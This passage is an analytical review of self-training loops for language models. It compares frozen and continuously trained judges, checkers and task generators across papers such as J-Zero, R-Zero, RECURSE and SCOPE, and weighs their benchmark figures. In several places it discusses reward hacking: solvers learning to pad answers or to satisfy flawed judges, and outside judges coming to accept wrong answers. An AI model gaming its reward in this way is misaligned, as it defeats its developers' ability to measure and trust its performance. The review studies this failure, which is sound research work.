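With these numbers, a 1% anchor stops bluffing from raising the reward only because the reward is a logarithm. A loop with the verdicts "correct" and "wrong", such as ASL, might need a larger anchor if it used true answers in this way. The example also assumes that a judge that can see the true answer isn't fooled by the bluff.

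Other systems have used anchors of a similar size without a judge. Yu and colleagues gave R-Few 1% to 5% of a human-written collection to guide both question writing and the solver's training. *TraPO* (2025) combines true answers on some problems with self-generated labels on the rest. Using 10% of the true labels, it nearly matches fully supervised training. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because ASL's 1% is a share of another system's training set and entered the loop in the third iteration, whereas Rentschler and Roberts used true answers throughout a run.

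Anchoring a judge to a few human labels can also make it look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports tuning a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54 and each repository counted once, the judge matched the human labels on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some labels therefore need to be kept out of the tuning to check whether it worked.

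## Judges that are trained inside the loop

The judge in ASL learned to repeat its own earlier verdicts, so its training had no obvious way to correct a wrong one. An influential earlier loop has the same weakness. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a reward model frozen after training on human preferences holds the solver back, because it can't improve as the solver does. They had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and judge them, hoping the two abilities would improve together.

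### A model that grades its own training data

Yuan and colleagues first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each later round, a fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, scored every answer out of 5 three times, and averaged the scores. For each prompt, direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest-scoring one.

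Suppose the model scores a short, correct answer 3.5 and a padded one 4.2. The padded answer becomes the preferred one in the training pair, so training makes padding more likely. The same network judges the next round, and its bias toward padding is probably no weaker than before. The loop can't correct the error because the mistaken score is its only label.

The judge did improve in this experiment. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds, with no new examples of judging. The human-checked examples at the start had raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The solver's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the referee. The researchers also favoured the later versions in blind ratings.

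Accuracy on tests with fixed answers fell over the same two rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. These drops are small, and the training prompts had little to do with either test, so the judge may not have caused them. The average answer also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking can happen in such a loop, and this run was too short to settle the question.

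### The argument that a frozen judge sets a ceiling

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *G-Zero* that a model trained on a judge's scores can improve only as far as the judge's capabilities allow. *J-Zero* adds that training pushes the solver towards answers the frozen judge already prefers, until the judge's scores no longer distinguish one answer from another.

The judge's ability to tell answers apart sets the limit here, and it may differ a lot from the judge's ability to write them. A reader can often recognise a better essay than they could write, so the limit may be above the judge's own level as a solver. The limit can also be below that level. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the GSM8K problems, but it still accepted most of the wrong answers in its prompt.

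The argument also doesn't cover what happens after the solver reaches the ceiling. Exact ties would stop GRPO, but the judge in J-Zero produces a continuous score, so ties should be rare. Training would then continue on tiny differences that may have nothing to do with quality. The solver should plateau if those differences are random, and get worse if they consistently favour some bad habit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, mentions both dangers, explaining that Meta-Rewarding also trains the judge because a stagnant judge saturates the feedback and causes reward hacking.

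Huang and colleagues avoid the ceiling by removing the judge. In their system, the task generator writes a question together with a hint. The solver answers once with the hint and once without it, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer. The task generator's reward is the average of

log p(token without the hint) − log p(token with the hint)

over the tokens of the unhinted answer. If the hint lowers the typical token's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the reward is about 0.69, before penalties for long hints and repeated questions.

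This reward measures how much the hint influences the solver, and a misleading hint can influence it too. Huang and colleagues prove that the solver approaches the best achievable policy in an idealised version of the loop, but the proof requires hinted answers to be better than unhinted ones most of the time. Their method therefore relies on this assumed order instead of a judge. *J-Zero* makes a similar assumption, but uses the ordered pairs to train a judge.

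### One iteration of J-Zero

In the main experiments, the task generator and solver both start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Base. The judge is a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model, which reads a task and an answer and returns a number. Each iteration trains the three in turn:

1. **Task generator, 5 updates.** The generator writes tasks, the solver answers each several times, and the judge's scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The generator earns 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition, so it learns to write tasks on which the solver scores badly.
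2. **Solver, 15 updates.** The loop keeps the tasks on which the judge's scores vary most from answer to answer. The solver trains on these with GRPO, using the judge's scores as its reward.
3. **Judge, 8 updates.** The judge trains on two kinds of answer pairs in equal numbers. Neither kind uses the judge's own scores as labels.

In the first kind of pair, the solver and the task generator answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better because the solver has trained to answer tasks well, while the generator has trained only to make them hard.

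The second kind compares the solver's one-shot answer with an answer built from subtasks. The task generator splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the generator combines the results. The combined answer counts as better because easier subtasks should lead to fewer mistakes.

The judge learns from both kinds through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into predictions about which of two items wins. If the judge scores the supposedly better answer s₁ and the other s₂, the predicted probability that the first wins is

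p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

and the loss is −log p. Training widens the gap s₁ − s₂ with a force proportional to 1 − p. The table gives three invented cases.

| Score of the "better" answer | Score of the "worse" answer | p | Loss | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Pairs on which the judge disagrees with the assumed order produce the largest corrections. These corrections help if the judge is wrong, but they do the most damage when the assumed order is wrong.

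### How often the assumed order is right

*J-Zero* checks the assumption by having Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger outside model, pick the better answer in each training pair. In the first iteration, the solver's answer beat the task generator's in 87.9% of comparisons. The figure later fell to about 66%, which the paper attributes to harder tasks on which both the solver and the generator do badly.

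The decomposed answers started much worse, winning only 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration. They didn't pass 50% until iteration 4, and later reached roughly 70% to 80%. Since the two kinds of pairs are equally common, about 55% of the judge's labels were right in the first iteration, barely better than chance.

Labels that always favour decomposed answers also let the judge reduce its loss by learning to recognise such answers, perhaps from their headings or length, without learning anything about quality.

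The best evidence against this comes from RM-Bench, an outside test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten iterations, or about 18% fewer errors. On hard pairs, in which the better response is the plainer one, accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. On easy pairs, in which the better response is also the more elaborate one, it fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. A judge that had mainly learned to reward elaborate formatting should have become worse on the hard pairs and better on the easy ones.

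The pairs that compare the solver with the task generator have a subtler weakness. Their labels don't use the judge's scores directly, but the solver was trained on those scores. If the judge overrates confident conclusions, the solver will learn to write them and the generator probably won't. The judge then learns from these pairs that the answer with the confident conclusion is better, which strengthens its original bias. The 66% win rate suggests that this bias hadn't come to dominate the judge's decisions within ten iterations, but it could in a longer run.

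### What happened when the judge stayed frozen

The next table gives the 4B solver's average scores. The first score column covers 11 tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following, whose answers or rules come from outside the loop. The second covers three open-ended writing and chat tests.

| Version | Fixed-answer tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
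| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, frozen 8B judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero, judge trained only on solver-over-generator pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero, judge trained only on decomposition pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| J-Zero, judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| J-Zero, frozen 3B judge | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| J-Zero, live 3B judge | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Training the 8B judge added 1.66 points on the fixed-answer tests and 4.44 on the open-ended ones. The frozen and live runs stayed close for three iterations. The frozen run then levelled off, while the live run kept rising on both averages through iteration 10, the last in the training budget.

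*J-Zero* interprets the split after iteration 3 as the point where the solver reached the limit of what the frozen judge could evaluate. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, but the paper doesn't test how well the frozen judge could rank the solver's later answers, which would be the most direct evidence.

On the open-ended tests, training with the frozen 3B judge led to a score 3.21 points higher than training with the frozen 8B judge, and only 1.23 points lower than training with the live 8B judge. This also complicates the explanation that the judge's capability sets the ceiling, because the 3B judge is less than half the size of the 8B judge. Size may be a poor guide to how useful a judge's scores are for training a particular solver, or the runs may vary a lot.

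Oddly, decomposition pairs also helped more than solver-over-generator pairs, even though most of their labels were wrong for the first three iterations. The early errors may have done little harm because the judge trains on only 512 pairs in each iteration. Some of the benefit may instead come from the scores changing at all, which Sarr's toy loop also did not rule out. Training the judge on the same pairs in random order would help distinguish these explanations.

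*J-Zero* also claims that R-Zero and G-Zero get worse after two iterations. The paper stops a method once either of its two averages begins to drop and reports the checkpoint before the drop. If a method has levelled off and each average is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least one will fall in the next iteration about three times out of four. We would therefore expect a drop at iteration 3 from a plateau as well as from a real decline. The plotted curves end at each method's best checkpoint, so they don't show what came next. J-Zero's own run is more convincing, because two averages are very unlikely to both rise for ten iterations by luck.

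### How much came from outside the loop

The judge in *J-Zero* starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems. Outside preferences therefore influence every score from the first iteration, although *J-Zero* describes its method as learning from zero data.

This matters most for the comparison with R-Zero, which has no such judge. Even with the judge frozen, J-Zero leads R-Zero by 3.08 points on the fixed-answer tests, about two-thirds of the full system's lead, and by 3.71 points on the open-ended ones, nearly half of the full lead there. Training the judge can't explain this part of the lead, and the pretrained reward model is the obvious candidate explanation. Comparing the full J-Zero with its frozen-judge version is a fairer test of training the judge, because both start with the same reward model.

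Two models that take no part in training score the three open-ended tests. Qwen3.6-27B judges AlpacaEval and half of Arena-Hard, and Gemma-4-31B judges the other half and a creative-writing test. The loop can't change their scoring because they are outside it, but they may share the training judge's weaknesses. When Zhou trained a solver to satisfy three judges at once, a fourth judge outside training went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%, while true accuracy didn't change. The same reward hacking can therefore raise an outside model's scores too.

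About two-thirds of J-Zero's improvement on the open-ended average comes from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 6.22 to 28.56. AlpacaEval adjusts for answer length, so longer answers probably don't explain the whole rise. Human ratings of a sample of answers would still be stronger evidence of improvement. For now, the smaller gain on the fixed-answer tests is the more reliable sign that training the judge helps.

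That gain needs replication, because the paper gives no error bars and doesn't report repeated training runs. The live judge beat the frozen one at both judge sizes and on both groups of tests, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance. But with the 3B judge, the difference on the fixed-answer tests was only 0.56 points. J-Zero also improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, by 1.89 points on the fixed-answer tests and 0.35 on the open-ended ones. The paper reports no frozen-judge run for that model.

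### Freezing a weak checker and a strong one

In J-Zero, a live judge's scores change during training, and the judge also becomes more accurate. Freezing the judge prevents both changes, so comparing live and frozen judges can't show whether the solver needs a judge that changes or just a better one. An experiment on a different kind of loop helps to separate these two possibilities.

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a judge, which takes the solver's place in this loop. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and returns YES or NO for each criterion. It makes eight such attempts for each answer. A *checker*, which is a copy of the same model, marks each attempt from 0 to 4, and the mark is the judge's reward. The checker receives the judge's new weights after every update.

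An earlier design, in which the checker also answered YES or NO instead of giving marks from 0 to 4, failed. Training the judge to answer YES more often made the checker do the same, because they shared weights. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while the judge's accuracy stayed at about 73%. With marks, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%.

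Liu and colleagues then compared the live checker with several replacements. Each cell in the table gives the figure from the best or selected checkpoint, followed by the figure from the end of training. The hard set has 100 prompts with human-verified labels. RubricBench tests whether the judge picks the preferred answer, HealthBench compares the judge's verdicts with those of physicians, and CheckEval measures how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings of summaries.

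| Source of the reward | Hard set (%) | RubricBench (%) | HealthBench (%) | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0.422 |
| Frozen 9B checker | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Frozen 27B checker | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 0.471 / 0.459 |
| Live 9B checker | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 |
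| Self-consistency | 65.3 / 56.5 | 73.1 / 73.0 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 0.447 / 0.435 |

On the hard set, a stronger checker that never changed did about as well as a weaker one that kept learning. The judge reached 73.1% with the frozen 27B checker and 73.7% with the live 9B checker, a difference well within sampling error for a set of about 250 criteria. With the frozen 9B checker, the judge reached only 62.7%, probably more because of that checker's limited ability than because it was frozen.

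A checker's own test score doesn't reliably predict how much it can improve another model. On the hard set, the smaller judge rose to 73.1% and stopped there, which fits the ceiling argument because the 27B model scores exactly the same when it acts as the judge itself. On RubricBench, however, the smaller judge reached 79.9%, above the 27B model's 78.6%. On HealthBench, it fell below its starting score, although the 27B model scores 85.5% there.

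Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that learning together is indispensable. At the selected checkpoints, the live checker is clearly better on HealthBench, and the frozen 27B checker is slightly better on RubricBench and CheckEval. By the end of training, the live checker's results get worse on all three benchmarks, while the 27B checker's results hardly change. The live checker's practical advantage is that it needs no larger model.

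The self-consistency run rewarded the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The judge ended at 56.5% on the hard set, lower than where it started. This resembles the majority-vote loops that rewarded wrong but consistent answers.

### When the live checker went wrong

The live checker began to fail while the judge's accuracy on the hard set was still rising. The checker's marks were correct in 21.5% of cases at first, 48.2% at step 130, and 36.0% at step 200. Liu and colleagues report that the late checker became lenient and gave mediocre work uniform marks of 3 or 4, which left the judge with less to learn from. After step 130, the judge's accuracy on the hard set rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, but its CheckEval correlation fell from 0.441 to 0.345, below its value before training.

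They selected the checkpoint at step 130 with an index that combines the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, measured as a share of the four-point scale:

index = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3.

At step 130, A was 0.737 and the average error was 1.03 points, which gives an index of about 0.74. At step 200, A was higher, but the error had risen to 1.32 points and the index was about 0.70. A and the error both depend on the human-verified labels, so outside information influenced the choice of when to stop even though it never entered the reward.

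The judge from step 130 was also useful when frozen for a single round of training. Liu and colleagues used it to label answer pairs, then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the labeled pairs. The larger model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose slightly from 80.87% to 81.46%. Labels from the original, untrained judge lowered it to 79.02%.

### A frozen judge with changing criteria

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* also uses a frozen judge, but trains a second model, the rubric generator, to write separate criteria for each question. The judge, a small model, scores the solver's answers against these criteria. The rubric generator receives a reward of 1 if its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise.

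Training the solver and the rubric generator in alternation gave an average of 69.5 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.4 to 68.7 when they trained one after the other. With a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, the average was 70.0. The trained criteria contain much of the solution, so the judge only has to check whether the answer matches them. Without these criteria, such a small model would probably judge difficult answers poorly.

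The ceiling argument therefore applies to the whole evaluator, including its instructions, and freezing the judge's weights holds only part of the evaluator constant. The rubric generator is still trained, on pairs that compare the solver's current answers with earlier ones and presumably label the newer answer as better. If the solver started to get worse, those labels would teach the rubric generator to write criteria that favour worse answers.

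## Freezing the model that writes the tasks

A solver can exploit a frozen judge by learning which bad answers the judge scores highly. If the task generator is frozen instead, the tasks may become too easy for the solver. Updating the generator can keep the tasks hard enough, but it can also make them repetitive, or so hard that the loop no longer labels them correctly.

### How R-Zero rewards a task

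*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same training cycle as R-Few, but without human examples. The generator again earns 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| for a mathematics question, where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one.

To discourage repetition, the loop groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If 20 questions in a batch of 100 are near-copies, each loses 0.2. Once trained, the generator writes 8,000 questions, and a data gate keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers match the vote.

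The target of 0.5 comes from a result about how much a solver can learn. If a solver earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). The solver's distance from the best possible policy, measured as a KL divergence, is at least

p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where β sets how strongly training favours varied outputs. The bound is highest at p = 0.5, so such questions guarantee the most room for improvement. But "best" here means best at earning the reward. If the vote is wrong, the bound measures how far the solver is from always giving the wrong answer.

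The next table shows what happens to one question as the solver becomes more consistent on it, assuming that its other answers scatter.

| Chance of the solver's usual answer | Generator's reward at that rate | Chance of passing the gate | Chance that all ten answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 89% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 62% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 7% | 35% |

A frozen generator keeps writing the same mix of questions. If the solver's accuracy on a typical question rises from 50% to 90%, the gate goes from keeping most of the questions to rejecting 93% of them. A live generator would earn a reward of only 0.2 for a question the solver gets right 90% of the time, so training would push it towards other questions.

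To measure what this training adds, Huang, Yu and colleagues also ran the loop with the generator frozen as the original model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, one iteration raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 48.06 with the trained generator and to 44.36 with the frozen one. The trained generator's advantage was smaller on the other three models, at 1.52 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.25 and 0.82 on two sizes of OctoThinker, a family built from Llama.

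After one iteration, the solver has had little time to outgrow the generator's questions, so this comparison mostly measures how well an untrained model writes questions. It doesn't show whether a trained generator needs to keep changing.

### Harder questions and worse labels

R-Zero's unfrozen generator has a drawback that appears over several iterations. The table shows the 4B model over four iterations, along with a version in which one network both generates and solves the tasks. The labels are the solver's majority votes, and Gemini, a Google model, checked whether they were right.

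| Iteration | Separate models: mathematics average | Separate models: labels correct | One shared model: mathematics average | One shared model: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

An earlier check in the same paper used GPT-4o on samples of 200 questions that had passed the gate. It found 79% of the labels correct in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The levels aren't comparable with those in the table, because the samples and the checker differed, but both series fall steadily.

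Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to harder questions, on which the majority answer is more often wrong. The solver from iteration 1 scored 59% on the first set of questions, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. As with the search agent's questions, the same pattern would appear if more of the questions were ambiguous. GPT-4o's own mistakes on hard questions could also contribute, since its answers were treated as correct. The generator's reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones, because the solver's answers split on both.

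Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that label errors are the main reason for the drop at iteration 4. Their smallest model, with 0.6B parameters, peaked after iteration 1, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% were correct. They suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases.

That comparison uses the labels from each model's last good iteration. In the iteration when the small model's score fell, 53.4% of its labels were right, while the 4B model improved in an iteration when 48.8% of its labels were right. The gap is 4.6 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if each figure comes from 500 questions. The two models may still differ in how much label noise they tolerate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks.

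### Freezing the generator after one iteration

In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether a partly trained generator needs to keep learning. Their loop handles open-ended tasks, such as writing long answers, summaries and plans. The generator reads a Wikipedia document, searches for related material and writes a task. The solver never sees the document and must search for what it needs.

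The judge is a frozen copy of the original model in every run. It reads the document, writes a list of criteria for the task and decides whether the solver's answer meets each one. The rubric score is the share of criteria met. The generator's reward uses the same formula as in R-Zero and is highest when the solver's average score is 0.5. The solver trains only on tasks where its average score is between 0.2 and 0.8.

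The ablation trained both roles of Qwen3-8B, generator and solver, for one iteration, then either kept updating the generator or froze it. The frozen generator still wrote new tasks, and the solver kept training. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by an outside model. The untrained model averaged 37.7.

| Generator | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
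| Live | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| Frozen after iteration 1 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

After the split, the solver gained 3.4 points with the live generator and 0.8 with the frozen one. The average rubric score during training fell from 0.53 to 0.48 in the live run but reached 0.71 in the frozen run. The frozen run therefore had the higher internal reward but the weaker solver. Easier tasks would also raise the score, so reward hacking isn't needed to explain this result.

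Kwan and colleagues conclude that the solver had outgrown the tasks. The rubric scores support this, but the timing fits less well. If the tasks became less useful as they became easier, the frozen run should have fallen behind by more in iteration 3 than in iteration 2, but it fell behind by 2.0 points in iteration 2 and only another 0.6 in iteration 3. A rubric score of 0.71 is also still within the loop's difficulty window.

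Alternatively, 20 training steps may have been too few to make a good generator, and the live one may have become better at writing tasks of any difficulty. Training the solver from iteration 1 on tasks from the frozen final generator would help distinguish the two explanations. If that solver did as well as the one in the live run, the generator's quality would matter more than keeping it matched to the solver.

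The frozen judge didn't prevent improvement in these short runs. It had an advantage over the search agent's untrained judge because it could read the document behind each task. When Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model that marks the answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the benchmark average changed by only 0.7 points. The size of the model that writes the criteria mattered more. Replacing the 8B version with a 4B one lowered the average by 2.8 points, mainly because the smaller model's criteria often left out specific facts from the document. Using a 32B version instead of the 8B one raised the average by only 0.5 points.

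The live generator also needed checks that each task named identifiable things and related to its document. Without these checks, it drifted towards generic tasks that still earned middling rubric scores, and the solver ended at 37.4. That was slightly below the untrained model, and also below the solver trained with a frozen generator and the checks.

### Testing whether two freezes add up

SCOPE's judge was frozen in both runs, so the comparison can't show how much a live generator would have helped alongside a live judge. J-Zero's generator was always live, so its frozen-judge run can't show how much a live judge would have helped alongside a frozen generator. Adding the losses from freezing each component gives the combined loss only if the components affect the solver independently.

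Checking this requires four runs of the same loop. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such runs. Its generator writes tasks in which the solver must call a software tool correctly, and each task has a hidden reference answer. A library of "skills", which changes during training, guides about half of the tasks. Each skill contains instructions, examples and validity checks for one type of task.

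A *feedback solver* attempts each new task ten times. Its success rate determines which tasks enter the training pool and how much reward the generator gets, which again peaks at a 50% success rate. Normally the feedback solver is the current solver, but it can be a frozen copy of the original one. The solver that the loop is meant to improve keeps training either way.

These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after five iterations, against 60.2 before training:

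| | Feedback solver live | Feedback solver frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Generator live | 66.7 | 63.7 |
| Generator frozen | 64.6 | 63.5 |

Freezing the generator cost 2.1 points, freezing the feedback solver cost 3.0, and freezing both cost 3.2. If the losses added up, freezing both would have cost 5.1. The difference is the overlap:

overlap = loss from the first freeze + loss from the second − loss from both together.

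The overlap here is 2.1 + 3.0 − 3.2 = 1.9 points. An overlap of zero would mean that the effects are independent. A negative overlap would mean that either component, if left unfrozen, can partly make up for freezing the other.

Comparing the rows and columns helps explain the overlap. Training the generator adds 2.1 points when the feedback solver is current, but only 0.2 when that solver is frozen. This makes sense because a generator with a frozen feedback solver learns to write tasks that the original solver gets right half the time, and those soon become too easy for the current one. Updating the feedback solver still adds 1.1 points when the generator is frozen, presumably because the updated solver selects better tasks from those the generator writes.

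The frozen generator's reported average of 64.6 may be an arithmetic error. The other three averages equal the mean of seven benchmark scores, but the frozen generator's seven scores have a mean of 64.1. Using 64.1 would raise its loss to 2.5 points and the overlap to about 2.3.

More than half of that corrected loss comes from one set of JavaScript tasks, on which freezing the generator led to a loss of 10 points and freezing both components led to a loss of only 2. There is no obvious reason why also freezing the feedback solver would undo most of the loss from freezing the generator, so this may be noise. Without the JavaScript tasks, the losses are 1.3 points for the generator, 3.4 for the feedback solver and 3.4 for both, which leaves a smaller overlap of 1.3 points.

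An overlap is harder to measure than a single loss because it combines four scores instead of two. If every score has a standard error of s, a loss has a standard error of about 1.4s and an overlap has one of 2s. Measuring an overlap as precisely as a loss therefore takes twice as many repeat runs of each version. Huang, Cheng and colleagues average eight answers to every benchmark question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

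Even with both components frozen, the solver gained 3.3 points over the untrained model, about half of the full system's gain. A version that trained the generator but had no skill library scored 64.1, no better than the frozen generator with the library. Good guidance for writing tasks seems to have mattered about as much as training the generator.

### Three generators that never adapt

Freezing might do less harm if the generator started out better. In *STRETCH the Boundaries*, Yu, Lee and Feng (2026) trained one model to write and solve planning problems in which code must find the best use of limited resources. The generator's reward rises with p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it too peaks at 50%. They compared this live generator with several replacements over six epochs, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

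An untrained, frozen generator gave the worst results. With a generator fine-tuned on examples and then frozen, the solver started much better but stopped improving after epoch 2. With GPT-4o-mini, an outside model that the loop didn't train, the solver also made strong early gains but plateaued about halfway through. The solver improved steadily only when the generator kept training too. A better starting generator seems to have delayed the plateau but not prevented it.

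Yu, Lee and Feng show these results as curves without giving the values in the text, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The comparison is also confounded, because both roles share one set of trainable weights in the main system and freezing the generator requires a separate copy. Using separate weights lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 63.6% to 55.6% even when both roles kept learning, so some of the loss in the frozen runs may come from separating the roles. The run with separate weights in which both roles kept learning would be a fairer baseline.

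Yu, Lee and Feng tested the effect of difficulty more directly by keeping the generator live and changing its target success rate. Accuracy on the same benchmark was 63.6% with a target of 50%, 56.7% with an easier target of 80%, and 50.5% with a harder target of 20%. Because the generator kept adapting in every version, this supports the claim that overly easy tasks slow learning. It also suggests that making the tasks too hard lowers accuracy more than making them too easy, at least on this benchmark.

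### A live generator that stops adapting

Updating the generator doesn't guarantee that its tasks will get harder as the solver improves. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five iterations. Between the first and second iterations, the solver's average success rate on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4B models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8B models, then hardly changed. Although the generator was still being updated, its tasks were already easier than those of SCOPE's frozen generator.

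R-Zero's own figures, in which each solver got about 50% of its current questions right, seem to contradict this, but they cover only questions that had passed the gate, which requires 30% to 70% agreement. Filtering this way tends to produce a success rate near the middle whatever the generator writes. At the end of the 8B run by Dineen and colleagues, only 6.4% of the generated questions fell inside the band.

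The likely cause is the same loss of variety that stopped the solver in Sarr's toy loop. Once the generator mostly writes question types that have already earned a reward, further updates change little.

R-Zero's repetition penalty doesn't catch this because it compares wording within a batch. Two questions can share few phrases and still test the same thing. Dineen and colleagues found that an estimate of the number of distinct question types stopped changing after the second iteration, while measures of repeated wording and of novelty stayed flat throughout, so monitoring the wording alone would have missed the problem.

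The remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a different random part of the generator's vocabulary in each batch, so the generator can't settle on one set of phrases. The blocking applies both during the generator's training and when it writes questions for the solver. The table gives the solver's average over six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations.

| Version | 4B models | 8B models |
|---|---|---|
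| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary live generator | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of the vocabulary blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of the vocabulary blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The ordinary loop left the 8B model half a point above where it started, even though its generator trained throughout. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary added 4.4 points. The same mask lowered the 4B model's score, perhaps because a smaller model is less able to write good questions without its usual words. Judging from the standard errors for each benchmark, the 4.4-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors, while neither difference for the 4B model reaches two.

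More varied questions could also be worse, and the mask did lower the accuracy of the generator's answers by about 7%. To separate variety from label errors, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. Over seven benchmarks, the model trained on the ordinary generator's questions averaged 38.2, and the one trained on the masked generator's questions averaged 41.3. Label errors can't explain that difference, but a difference in the number of questions might, because in a similar check the masked generator produced about twice as many with correct answers.

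These final sets were fixed, and even the ordinary one improved the fresh model by 8.1 points. Five iterations of the live loop improved a 4B model by about the same amount, on a slightly different set of benchmarks. A fixed set of tasks can evidently improve a model a lot if the answers are right, at least until the solver has learned what it can from the set.

### When one model writes and solves

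Absolute Zero avoids R-Zero's label problem by using programming puzzles. One model writes a short program with an input and an output, hides one of the three, and then tries to work it out. A Python interpreter checks the answer. The loop can still stall, because the interpreter can check whether a puzzle is valid and its answer correct, but not whether the puzzle is worth solving.

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a run of the method on a seven-billion-parameter coding model. Within 200 steps, the success rate rose to nearly 100% and levelled off, while the programs became shorter, with fewer variables and branches and less nesting. By step 100, some did little more than multiply a number by three.

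They compared this run with a loop of four task generators and four solvers. Each was a separate *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added to the same frozen base model. A generator received a higher reward when its puzzles were hard for the particular solver it faced, as long as that solver sometimes succeeded. Success rates rose and fell as each side adapted to the other, and the programs became more complex.

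The solvers in this group earned a lower reward during training, but the adapters did better on outside tests. They averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, where the single model scored 17.3%, and 38.2% on mathematics, where it scored 34.1%. The comparison favours the group in one respect, because the group trained eight adapters and regularly replaced the weakest. The error bars show the spread among adapters that trained together, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the whole run were repeated.

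A smaller version with one generator and one solver gives a cleaner comparison with the single model. It also avoided the near-perfect success rate and beat the single model on most benchmarks, so separating the roles seems to account for at least part of the benefit.

A rough calculation suggests why sharing weights might favour easy puzzles. If the solver succeeds on a share ρ of its attempts, the generator earns 1 − ρ, or nothing if every attempt fails. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one in the right format. When at least one attempt succeeds, the two rewards add up to

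(1 − ρ) + ρ − 0.5 × (1 − ρ) = 0.5 + 0.5ρ.

The combined reward of the puzzle writer and the solver is highest when the solver always succeeds. Training doesn't maximise this total directly, because the algorithm uses the writer's reward for each puzzle and the solver's reward for each answer. But when both roles share weights, an update for one also changes the other, and the combined reward doesn't discourage easy puzzles.

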